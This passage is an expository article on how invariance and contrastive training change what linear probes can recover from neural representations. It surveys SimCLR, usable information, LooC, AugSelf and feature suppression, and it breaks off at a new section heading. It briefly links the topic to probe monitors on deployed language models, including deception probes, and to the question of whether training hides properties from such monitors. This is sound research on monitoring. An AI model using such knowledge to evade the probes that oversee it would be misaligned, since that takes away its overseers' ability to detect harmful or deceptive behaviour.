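# How Invariance Training Changes What Probes Can Read from Learned Representations

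## Representations, invariance and probes

Invariance training methods make a neural network respond identically, or nearly so, to inputs that differ only in some chosen respect. For example, an image network may process the same photograph in several colourings during training. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, grows when the network's results for those colourings differ. A language model may process the same question with and without a hint about the expected answer, and training then makes the two responses, or the computations behind them, more similar. Researchers usually call this consistency training when they apply it to language models. The colour and the hint are nuisances here, meaning properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task.

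Researchers also study such networks with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from the numbers in one of the network's internal layers. Some companies run probes as monitors on models in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, work that contributed to monitors on the public versions of Google's language model Gemini. If training makes a network ignore a property, a probe may no longer be able to detect that property in the network's layers. Determining whether this happens, and at which layer, requires a few exact definitions.

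### Layers and linear probes

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies the vector from the previous layer by learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The vector that a layer produces for an input x is called that layer's representation of x, or its activations. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, ends in a representation of 2,048 numbers. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream.

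Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network, and they compared these probes to thermometers at different places in a machine. For a yes-or-no property the procedure is short. The researcher collects inputs with known labels, say y = 1 for pictures of trucks and y = 0 for the rest, runs each one through the network and stores the representation h from the chosen layer. Logistic regression then turns h into a probability:

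p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy over the labelled examples,

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

which is close to zero when the probe gives the correct label a high probability and grows large for confident mistakes. With more than two classes, a matrix W and the softmax function take the place of w and σ. The fitting problem is convex, so a bad score cannot come from an optimiser stuck in a local minimum. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, and the researcher scores the probe on examples that played no part in the fitting.

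Language-model probes work the same way, except that one must also choose which tokens to use. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard linear probe as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) fits one probe per layer on the last token of the model's answer, with a penalty on large weights. For their linear baseline, Kramár and colleagues average w·h over all tokens of a prompt at a middle layer and flag the prompt when the resulting probability exceeds a threshold. The model computes these activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

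Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the kind of classifier and the labelled data as well as on the network.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be the map from an input to its representation, and t a transformation of the input. The representation is invariant to t if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x.

If an encoder f produces the same vector for a photograph x of a red car and for a copy t(x) with the car recoloured blue, it is invariant to that recolouring. A probe g receives only the encoder's output, so g(f(t(x))) = g(f(x)), and any probe, however large, must give both photographs the same answer. An input's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the chosen transformations can produce. Under exact invariance, the encoder maps the whole orbit to a single vector.

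Equivariance is the weaker requirement that the representation change in a predictable way:

f(t(x)) = M_t f(x)

where M_t is a map that depends on the transformation but not on the image. Invariance is the special case in which M_t leaves the vector alone. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, give a clean example with HOG features, a hand-designed description that divides an image into cells and counts the directions of the edges in each. Mirror the image left to right, and the new features are the old ones in a different order: cells swap sides, and within each cell the counts for mirror-image directions trade places. M_t is then a permutation. Nothing has disappeared, and a probe could still tell whether an image had been mirrored, provided that mirrored and unmirrored images differ in some regular way in the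 first place.

Lenc and Vedaldi also require M_t to be simple, for instance linear. Without this condition, any invertible f would count as equivariant, because M_t could undo f, transform the image and apply f again. Simplicity also matters because a linear classifier often processes the representation next.

Trained networks seldom satisfy either equation exactly. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, note that training on transformed inputs moves a network towards the symmetry but does not guarantee it. A network trained to ignore a property may therefore still contain traces of it.

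### One step of contrastive training

An augmentation is a transformation that the training program applies to its inputs, such as cropping or recolouring. Contrastive training uses augmentations to produce approximate invariance without labels. Its loss pulls together the representations of two augmented versions of the same input and pushes apart the representations of different inputs. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), is a good example to follow through a single step.

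The program draws a batch of N images. It makes two altered copies, or views, of each, every time with a fresh random crop, colour distortion and blur, so the batch now holds 2N views. Every view passes through the backbone, the part of the network that the researchers will keep, here a ResNet-50 whose output h has 2,048 numbers. Next comes the projection head, a small network with one hidden layer that turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers. The program then computes the cosine similarity between all pairs of z vectors, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two views i and j of the same image the loss is

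ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all other views in the batch. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The program averages ℓ over all matching pairs, in both orders, and adjusts the weights of the backbone and head to lower this average.

This is a version of the InfoNCE loss, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced. It is the cross-entropy for classifying which of a set of candidates is the true partner of view i. The largest batch that Chen and colleagues used had 8,192 images, which gives 16,382 wrong candidates for each view.

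A small example shows how the loss produces invariance. Suppose there are two images with two views each, τ = 0.5, and view i has similarity 0 to both views of the other image. If its similarity to its own partner is 1, the loss is −log(e² / (e² + 2)), about 0.24. If z also encodes the random tint of each view, and this lowers the partner's similarity to 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.55. Training lowers the loss again by removing the tint from z. The wrong candidates keep the network from reaching perfect invariance by giving every image the same vector. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) combines both requirements: the representation of one input should stay tightly concentrated across its transformations, while representations as a whole should spread widely over the space.

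Chen and colleagues distorted colour because a network could otherwise solve the matching task without learning anything about objects. Two crops of one photograph usually share a palette, and the researchers found that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart. When they raised the distortion from one eighth of their standard strength to full strength, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen backbone rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same change slightly lowered the accuracy of networks trained on labels, from 77.0% to 75.7%.

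After training, the researchers throw the projection head away and keep h. The loss acts on z, and reaches h only through the head.

### Mutual information, and why depth can help a probe

Saying that a representation has "lost" colour calls for a measure of what a vector reveals about a property. In information theory the uncertainty about a variable X is its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. Four equally likely outcomes make 2 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

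I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. It does not depend on how one variable encodes information about the other. Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrated this on all 65,536 black-and-white 4×4-pixel images by comparing an image filter's outputs on each original and on a rotated copy. When they scrambled the output labels without merging any, mutual information stayed at its maximum, while a similarity score that depends on geometry dropped towards chance. When they mapped several outputs to one, both measures fell.

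Van den Oord and colleagues showed that their loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, I ≥ log N − L, where N is the size of the line-up and L the loss. Many later papers took this to mean that contrastive training works by maximising information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) reject that reading in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. If the true value is 2 bits, the bound can reach at most 1.19 bits with a line-up of four and 1.93 with a line-up of 64, and it stays below 2 for any finite line-up. The bound also concerns only information that two views share. If the program draws a new tint for each view, the views do not share that tint, and the loss does not reward keeping it. A low contrastive loss therefore does not show that the network has kept most of what was in the image.

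Information can only shrink on its way through a network. If Z depends on X only through Y, the data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A later layer cannot hold more information about the input, or about any property of the input such as its colour, than the layer that feeds it. In a transformer, this limit applies to the vectors at all token positions taken together. The vector at the last token can still gain information with depth, because attention moves information between positions.

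Alain and Bengio found that probes did better with depth, although one would expect them to do worse. They probed ResNet-50 for the object classes it had learned to recognise, and the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers. Part of this drop may come from the set-up. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel into a single number, which gave the probe three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the last block. Their experiment with a small network for handwritten digits avoids this problem. Before training, when the weights were random, a linear probe's error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% at a deeper layer. Random layers add no information about the digits, but they can rearrange the existing information in ways that suit a linear classifier better.

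Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone on the savannah. Training a network on a classification task makes the classes easier for a linear classifier to separate at the last layer and, as a by-product, at earlier layers too.

Probe accuracy does not improve steadily with depth in every network or for every property. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, probed language models for deceptive answers and found that accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle, and then declined slightly. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the best layer of the smallest model was layer 8 of 26. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain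 such curves by two opposing trends. As depth increases, the true mutual information falls or stays level, while the property becomes easier to separate linearly. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so the estimate can rise even as the true value falls. In a 24-layer speech model, their linear probe for spoken words did best in the middle layers. When they trained the model's remaining layers as a larger probe, the estimates were higher throughout.

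### Usable information, with four images

Mutual information is thus a poor guide to what a particular probe can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the probe part of the definition. Let V be a set of permitted predictors, for example all logistic regressions. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) for the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

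I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V it differs, because computation can create usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text, but an ordinary language classifier gets almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. For a logistic-regression probe, the formula amounts to the entropy of the labels minus the best loss the probe can reach. Choi and colleagues treat this number as an imperfect estimate of mutual information, whereas Xu and colleagues treat it as the quantity worth measuring.

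The choice of V affected probe accuracy in the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues. A linear classifier on their features identified the speech sound correctly 64.6% of the time, and a classifier with a single hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same features.

An example with four images shows how these notions differ. Suppose the only possible inputs are four equally likely images: a red car, a blue car, a red truck and a blue truck. The input then carries 2 bits, one for colour and one for vehicle type. The table gives the output of three possible encoders.

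| Image | Keeps everything | Colour-invariant | Keeps everything, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Blue car | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Red truck | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Blue truck | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) |

The colour-invariant encoder keeps 1 bit. A probe for the vehicle scores 100%, while a probe for colour scores 50%, which is chance. No other classifier could do better on colour, because one red and one blue vehicle share each output. The mutual information between output and colour is therefore zero, and so is the usable information for every V.

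The mixed encoder still holds both bits. Its second number is 0 for the red car and the blue truck and 1 for the other two, so neither number reveals colour by itself. The best logistic regression for colour assigns a probability of one half to every image, which means zero usable information for linear probes. A probe with one hidden layer can combine the two numbers and classify every image correctly. A linear probe for colour cannot distinguish this encoder from the colour-invariant one. Belinkov remarks that researchers have drawn two different conclusions from low probe scores, either that a property is absent or that it is not usable.

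The even split in this world also matters, because if three quarters of the cars were red and three quarters of the trucks blue, a colour probe on the invariant encoder would score 75% by predicting colour from vehicle type alone.

### Three views of what invariance training does

Some researchers hold that invariance training discards information that later users of the network need. The simplest argument for this view is that if f(t(x)) = f(x), the representation can't be used to distinguish x from t(x). Van den Oord and colleagues raised a similar concern before SimCLR, noting that features from image classifiers transfer well to related tasks but lack colour information, which a captioning program would need.

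Another possibility is that the colour is missing from z, the output of the projection head, but still present in h, the head's input, or a few layers further back. SimCLR's loss compares augmented views at z, and the data processing inequality allows earlier layers to hold more information. If so, the remedy is to probe an earlier layer.

The remaining view welcomes the loss of information. Probes are fragile when conditions change. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If a representation does not vary with a nuisance property, a probe cannot rely on that property, so it should need fewer examples and transfer better. Supporters of this view and of the discarding view can agree entirely about what a layer contains, but they disagree about whether anyone will want the missing property later. Someone building a monitor is likely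 to want it, and so needs to know whether a probe can find a property that the network was trained to ignore.

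## The case that invariance training discards what later tasks need

Designers choose a network's augmentations before they know every task it will be used for. If they train it to ignore colour, it may perform badly for a botanist who later wants to sort flowers by species. The argument that this is a serious problem starts with a short proof about exact invariance. Trained networks are only approximately invariant, so the rest of the argument relies on experiments. Researchers either train networks with different augmentations and compare what probes can predict from them, or make a network sensitive to an augmentation again and check whether accuracy recovers.

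### What exact invariance rules out

Under exact invariance, all members of an orbit share one vector, so a probe's answer can depend only on which orbit the input belongs to. Write O for that orbit. If the probe has to predict a property Y, such as the colour of a car, it cannot do better than to answer with the most common value of Y in each orbit:

accuracy ≤ E[ max_y P(Y = y | O) ]

For a numerical property, such as the angle of an object, researchers usually report R², the share of the variance in Y that the probe's predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always answers with the average. The corresponding limit is

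R² ≤ Var(E[Y | O]) / Var(Y)

which is the share of the variance that lies between orbits, as opposed to within them. Both limits hold for every kind of probe and any amount of labelled data.

For the four images of cars and trucks, the first limit gives the same colour-probe scores as before, 50% when colour is unrelated to vehicle type and 75% when three quarters of the cars are red and three quarters of the trucks are blue.

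Even small augmentations can remove a property when the invariance is exact. Suppose hues lie on a circle, with red at 0° and cyan at 180°, and let x_h be a copy of one photograph recoloured to hue h. Suppose also that the network f is exactly invariant to hue shifts of up to 10° from any starting hue. Then f(x_0) = f(x_10), f(x_10) = f(x_20), and so on, so after eighteen steps f(x_0) = f(x_180). The red and cyan copies have the same vector, although no single augmentation turned red into cyan. The representation retains no information about the hue of the copy, and the same would be true if the shifts were limited to 1°.

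*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to brightness. Any image becomes entirely white if it is brightened enough times. A network that was exactly invariant to brightness shifts would therefore have to give the same vector to images of a cat, a truck and a blank white square. Networks trained with brightness shifts can distinguish cats from trucks, so their invariance cannot be exact.

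Approximate invariance is much less restrictive. Suppose a 10° shift moves the representation by at most a small distance ε. Red and cyan are 18 such shifts apart, so the triangle inequality allows the representations of the red and cyan copies to be up to 18ε apart. An encoder might use two of its numbers to place the hue on a circle of radius r. A 10° shift then moves the vector by about 0.17r, while red and cyan lie 2r apart, more than eleven times as far. A linear probe can separate them easily if little else changes those two numbers.

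Common training recipes do not enforce full invariance to hue. The usual recipe for MoCo-v2, a contrastive method much like SimCLR, changes the colours of 80% of views, shifting the hue by at most a tenth of the colour circle in either direction, and turns 20% of views grey. In most pairs, the two views still have roughly the same hue, so encoding it can lower the loss. Only experiments can show how close trained networks come to the limit described by the proof.

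### The right views depend on the task

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, gave the most influential account of how to choose augmentations. An older principle, InfoMax, held that a representation should capture as much information about the input as possible. Tian and colleagues added what they called the InfoMin principle, by which two good views have in common only the information that the later task requires. If x is the image, v₁ and v₂ are the views and y is the label, this means

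minimise I(v₁; v₂), subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

The constraint ensures that each view keeps all the information the image contains about the label. *Information-guided pixel augmentation for pixel-wise contrastive learning* (2022) restates two conditions that the encoder must then meet. The encoder is sufficient if its output keeps all the information v₁ contains about v₂, so that I(f(v₁); v₂) = I(v₁; v₂). It is minimal if, among all sufficient encoders, it keeps the least other information. Given optimal views, a minimal sufficient encoder is optimal for the task.

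In the four images of cars and trucks, the best views depend on the task. If the task is to name the vehicle, the views should share only the vehicle type, so the program should redraw the colour at random for each view. For naming the colour, the program should instead keep the colour and redraw the vehicle, so no pair of views is optimal for both tasks. Under the principle, the minimal sufficient encoder for the vehicle task is preferable because it contains no information about colour.

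Tian and colleagues concluded that optimal views depend on the task, and they proposed a way to learn good views when the task is known. They also recommended stronger augmentation as a practical way to remove excess information. However, someone who publishes a general-purpose network does not know the task, and so risks removing information that turns out to be useful. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) still makes this criticism of what it calls the "Invariance Explanation" of contrastive learning. It argues that the choice of augmentations determines which factors count as nuisances, and that a later task may need one of those factors. The paper argues for a different account of why contrastive learning works.

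### Networks that saw only some augmentations

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, tested the idea by training three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different augmentations. Each trained with MoCo-v2 for 200 passes through the data. The Default model received the usual mix of random crops, left-right flips, colour changes, greyscale and blur. The Spatial model received only the crops and flips, and the Appearance model only the colour changes, greyscale and blur.

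The researchers first checked whether each network had become invariant to its own augmentations. They compared the representation of an image with that of a transformed copy, using the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = √[ (f(x) − f(t(x))) Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − f(t(x)))ᵀ ]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation over many images. Dividing by the covariance prevents a few highly variable directions from dominating the result. They also computed a cosine similarity in the rescaled space, where 1 means perfect invariance, and averaged both measures over 1,000 photographs and, for most transformations, 256 settings of the transformation.

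For hue changes, the similarity was 0.99 in the Appearance model, 0.93 in the Default model and 0.42 in the Spatial model. An untrained network scored 0.60, so training only on crops and flips had made the Spatial model more sensitive to hue. For rotation the order was reversed, with 0.70 in the Spatial model, 0.45 in the Default model and 0.09 in the Appearance model, although no model had trained on rotations. Photographs of real objects gave similar results. When the camera moved around an object, the Spatial model scored 0.88 and the Appearance model 0.64. Changes in lighting were an exception on two datasets, where the Spatial model was more invariant. Ericsson and colleagues think this is because a moving spotlight in a dark room hides different parts of the object, much as a crop does.

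They then predicted the hidden settings of computer-rendered scenes from the frozen representations using kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships as well as straight ones. The R² for the spotlight's colour was 0.91 with the Spatial model but only 0.22 with the Appearance model. For the object's colour, it was 0.93 and 0.56. The Appearance model did better on the three rotation angles, at 0.79 to 0.84 against 0.62 to 0.67. The losses are large for the colour of the object and the spotlight, and the weakness of a linear probe cannot explain them. They are also uneven, since the Appearance model still reached an R² of 0.88 for the background colour and the Spatial model kept most of the information about position and rotation.

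The last test used linear probes on ordinary tasks. The table gives accuracy for the three recognition tasks and R² for the three position tasks. The last column gives results for a probe trained on the concatenated representations of all three models.

| Task | Untrained | Default | Spatial | Appearance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
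| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Flowers (species) | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 300W (facial landmarks) | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| CelebA (facial landmarks) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Leeds Sports Pose (body pose) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

On flowers, the Appearance model was no better than an untrained network. On the 300W faces, where the task is to locate points such as the corners of the eyes, the Spatial model was worse than an untrained network. For body pose, the difference between the two specialised models was within the error bars. The joined representation did well on every task. Its size does not explain this, because three separately trained Default models, joined in the same way, reached only 0.52 on 300W.

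Ericsson and colleagues conclude that different tasks benefit from opposite invariances. The landmark results on 300W support this directly. The Default recipe adds crops and flips to the Appearance recipe, which lowered R² from 0.68 to 0.47. The flower results are harder to interpret. The Default recipe also adds colour changes, greyscale and blur to the Spatial recipe, which raised flower accuracy from 0.74 to 0.83 even though it made the network almost invariant to hue. If colour invariance by itself ruined flower recognition, the Default model should have done worse than the Spatial model. Something else must have contributed to the Appearance model's flower accuracy of 0.20.

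Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, varying only the strength of colour distortion. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, at several strengths and estimated the mutual information between its representation and a histogram of the image's colours. As distortion increased, the mutual information fell, and so did accuracy on colour-sensitive tasks. They report that networks trained on labels can lose information in the same way, because training assigns the same label to every altered copy of an image.

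However, augmentation does not always remove sensitivity. *SEIS* (2026) introduces separate scores for invariance and equivariance and applies them to networks trained with and without affine augmentation, which includes geometric changes such as shifts and rotations. In a classification network, augmentation raised the deepest layer's invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and an equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. A layer can apparently become more tolerant of a transformation while also representing it in a more orderly way.

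### Repairs as a test of the diagnosis

If invariance training causes these losses, a network made sensitive to an augmentation again should do better on tasks that need the property the augmentation changes, and only slightly better on other tasks. Several groups have built such networks.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give each augmentation its own projection head on a shared backbone. Suppose the augmentations are rotation and colour change. The program makes a first view q of an image, a second view k₀ with a new rotation and new colours, a third view k₁ with the same rotation as q but new colours, and a fourth view k₂ with the same colours but a new rotation. One head has to match q with k₀, as in ordinary contrastive learning. The rotation head has to match q with k₁ and treat k₀ and k₂ as wrong candidates, although they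 show the same image. It can succeed only if the backbone encodes rotation. For n augmentations the loss is

L = −1/(n+1) · { log [ E₀₀ / (E₀₀ + N₀) ] + Σ_{i=1..n} log [ E_ii / (Σ_{j=0..n} E_ij + N_i) ] }

where E_ij is the exponential of the similarity between q and k_j in head i, divided by the temperature, and N_i is the sum of the corresponding terms for other images. The researchers call the method leave-one-out contrastive learning, or LooC.

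They tested LooC on a task that depends entirely on rotation, in which a linear probe identifies which of four ways a photograph has been turned. The probe scored 61.1% on an ordinary MoCo network, 43.3% when rotation was added to the training augmentations, and 65.2% with LooC and the same augmentations. Accuracy on a 100-class part of ImageNet changed much less, from 81.0% with ordinary MoCo to 79.4% with rotation added and 80.2% with LooC.

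A further experiment by Xiao and colleagues complicates this apparent confirmation. They trained a network on rotated images in which both views always had the same angle, so the loss did not push the network to ignore rotation and could even reward it for encoding the angle. The probe still scored only 45.5%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from training on rotated images at all, rather than from the pressure towards invariance. One plausible reason is that a network learns what upright looks like when it is trained only on upright photographs, but not when every orientation is equally common. LooC removes the pressure towards invariance, but it also trains a rotation head that cannot succeed without the angle. Its success therefore shows that the information is useful and that a network can learn it, but not that the contrastive loss had removed it.

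LooC's gains on other tasks were moderate. When colour change was the augmentation under study in both methods, LooC raised accuracy from 36.2% to 41.2% on iNaturalist, a collection of about 1,000 species, and from 36.7% to 40.1% on 200 kinds of birds. Accuracy on flower recognition from five examples per species rose only from 67.9% to 68.2%. When both methods used colour, rotation and texture changes, the iNaturalist gain shrank to about two percentage points.

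Lee and colleagues took a more direct route. Their method, AugSelf, adds a second head φ that receives the backbone's representations of two views and predicts how the augmentations of these views differed, for example how much further one program run shifted the colours than the other. The total loss is

L = L_SSL + λ (L_crop + L_colour)

where L_SSL is the ordinary invariance loss, the other terms are the errors in the predicted crop and colour differences, and λ sets their weight. This requires augmentations whose settings one can write down as numbers.

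The AugSelf ablation is the most specific evidence for the diagnosis because it adds one prediction at a time. With SimSiam, a method that pulls views together without using wrong candidates, a linear probe scored 59.2% on flowers. Predicting crop differences raised this to 62.1%, and predicting colour differences raised it to 71.1%. On food photographs, the same two changes raised accuracy from 34.0% to 35.7% and 40.3% respectively. On the network's training dataset, neither prediction added as much as one point. Restoring colour helped most on tasks where colour should matter. The output of the ordinary projection head stayed about as invariant as before, with a mean similarity between original and augmented images of 0.925 with AugSelf and 0.926 without it. One backbone could therefore satisfy the invariance loss and still keep colour information, provided that another part of the loss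 rewarded keeping it.

Later methods train directly for equivariance. SIE (Garrido and colleagues, 2023) splits the representation into an invariant and an equivariant part. *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT* (Yerxa, Feather and colleagues, 2024) describes how SIE uses a separate network to convert the augmentation settings into the weights of the head. This solves a problem with EquiMod, an earlier method that gave the head the settings as an additional input. Garrido and colleagues found that the head could learn to ignore that input, which reduced training to ordinary invariance training.

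Yerxa and colleagues themselves need no access to the settings. Their program applies the same two random augmentations, A and B, to two different images. One head receives the usual invariance loss. In the other head, the difference between views A and B of the first image should match the difference between views A and B of the second, and should not match the differences that other augmentations produce. If z are the vectors in the first head and z̃ those in the second, the loss is

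L_total = (1 − λ) · L([z₁ᴬ, z₂ᴬ], [z₁ᴮ, z₂ᴮ]) + λ · L(z̃₁ᴬ − z̃₁ᴮ, z̃₂ᴬ − z̃₂ᴮ)

where L is any standard invariance loss. The method did what it was meant to do inside the network, since a linear probe could predict the augmentation settings better from the new representations. It also improved predictions of the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, which was the researchers' main aim.

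The gains on later tasks depended on the amount of training data. Yerxa and colleagues compared three invariance losses with and without the new term on six classification tasks. After training on 100 ImageNet classes, the new term improved 14 of the 18 reported scores. After training on all 1,000 classes, it improved five, lowered nine and left four unchanged. The networks without the new term, which had trained with colour distortion, already reached 92.7% to 93.9% on flower classification. The researchers suggest that the tasks may have become too easy, or that larger and more varied data may reduce the benefit of equivariance for a more fundamental reason.

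This is the most serious problem for the claim that invariance training harms later tasks in general. However, all six tasks are image classification, which the standard augmentations suit well. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also tests other kinds of task. It applies the invariance and equivariance losses at different layers of a vision transformer trained on the full ImageNet, and reports consistent improvements in classification and larger ones in tasks that depend on position, such as object detection with a frozen backbone. The equivariance loss therefore seems to help even with a larger dataset when a task needs the property that invariance training suppresses.

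Other recent methods keep the basic design and change how the network represents the effect of an augmentation. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) predicts the shift that an augmentation with settings a should cause,

ẑ = z + φ(z, ψ(a))

where z is the embedding of the original image and φ and ψ are learned functions. A contrastive loss then pulls ẑ towards the actual embedding of the augmented image and away from the embeddings of other images. *EquiCaps* (2025) adopts the SIE test set-up, which uses linear probes for object class and hue but a three-layer network for rotation and position. A good score for rotation in that set-up shows that the information is present, but not that a linear monitor could use it. In medical imaging, *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives less weight to augmented views that the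 model rates as unreliable, so that training does not erase variation that a diagnosis may depend on.

### Feature suppression

Contrastive training can also lose a property that no augmentation alters, because an easier feature shared by the views can keep the model from learning it. Researchers call this feature suppression. The shared palette that Chen and colleagues disrupted with colour distortion is one such easy feature. Chen, Luo and Li (2021) later studied feature suppression with artificial images in which they controlled how much information the views shared.

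An easy feature can keep the network from learning a harder one because of the form of the loss. Let p be the probability that the network assigns to the correct partner of a view. The gradient that increases the similarity of the two views is proportional to 1 − p. If an easy feature raises p to 0.99, this gradient is one-fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5, so a harder feature that would also help identify the partner has little influence on the weights.

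Tamkin and colleagues measured the loss in probe accuracy by placing simple objects over the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. After SimCLR training on the plain photographs, a linear probe identified the subject of the photograph 86.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 58.8% when each training image also included four copies of a handwritten digit. For sound, a probe's accuracy on spoken digits fell from 97.0% to 64.6% when the recordings also contained background noise from a café, machinery or traffic.

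Feature suppression may also explain the Appearance model's failure on flowers. That model trained without random crops, so both views of an image had the same layout. The network could probably match them by the positions of edges, without using colour or learning features that distinguish species. Ericsson and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for why the Default model did better, since that model had the same colour augmentations but could not rely on a fixed layout.

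### The objection from feature dropout

Tamkin and colleagues use suppression to argue against the InfoMin advice that augmentations should preserve whatever a later task needs. They point out that researchers do not follow this advice. Standard recipes shift hues and remove colour, although colour helps to identify birds. If researchers wanted invariance to colour, they could more simply convert every image to greyscale before training, but they usually don't. Tamkin and colleagues propose that augmentations work as feature dropout, removing an easy feature some of the time so that the network has to learn others as well.

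To test this, they removed the overlaid object from a fraction of the views during training. Recognition of the photograph improved, and at some rates of removal a linear probe could still identify the overlaid object well. They obtained similar results with a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter each image, within a fixed limit, to make matching as hard as possible. Although the viewmaker often learned to obscure the overlaid digit, probes did better on both tasks than after training with the standard augmentations, scoring 69.3% versus 58.8% on the photograph and 94.3% versus 86.7% on the digit. With overlaid letters, recognition of the photograph was slightly worse with the viewmaker than with the standard augmentations (71.9% versus 74.8%).

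A control experiment supports their explanation. When the researchers prevented the viewmaker from altering the overlaid object, accuracy on the photographs fell from 79.8% to 26.0% with shapes, from 71.9% to 23.2% with letters and from 69.3% to 50.7% with digits. The benefit to photograph recognition therefore depended on destroying information that the other task needed.

Tamkin and colleagues also prove a version of this in a linear model. An input consists of K separate features, each a random vector u_k. For each feature there is one meaningful direction μ_k, and only along this direction does the other view v_k resemble u_k:

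μ_k·v_k = α_k (μ_k·u_k) + √(1 − α_k²) ξ

Here ξ is random noise and α_k, between 0 and 1, measures how well augmentation preserves the feature. The network learns one vector θ_k for each feature and outputs θ_k·u_k. Learning a feature means turning θ_k towards μ_k or −μ_k. If θ_k is ω radians from the nearer of the two, the best linear classifier for that feature has an error rate of ω/π, which is 50% at a right angle and zero when aligned.

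Their theorem shows that if training adds noise to feature k′, which lowers α_k′, one step of gradient descent on average turns the vectors of other features closer to their correct directions than it would without the noise. The theorem requires that feature k′ has been partly learned, that the other feature has not yet been learned well, and that the weights are small. The proof relies on the factor 1 − p. Noise in an easy feature makes matching harder, which lowers p and so makes the updates to the remaining features larger. In simulations with 50 easy features and one weak feature, adding noise to the easy ones made the network learn the weak one much faster and only slightly impaired its learning of the easy ones.

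These results refute the rule that a good augmentation never destroys information that a later task needs. They also weaken any inference from the augmentations used in training to the properties missing from the representation. But they do not contradict the orbit argument, because the augmentations in these experiments removed a feature only some of the time. If a program removes the digit from each view with probability one half, both views still show it in a quarter of the pairs, and in those pairs encoding the digit lowers the loss. The theorem guarantees faster learning only for features other than the one that receives the noise. If the noise reduces α_k′ to zero, the two views no longer share the noisy feature, and encoding it does not lower the contrastive loss.

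## The case that earlier layers keep the information

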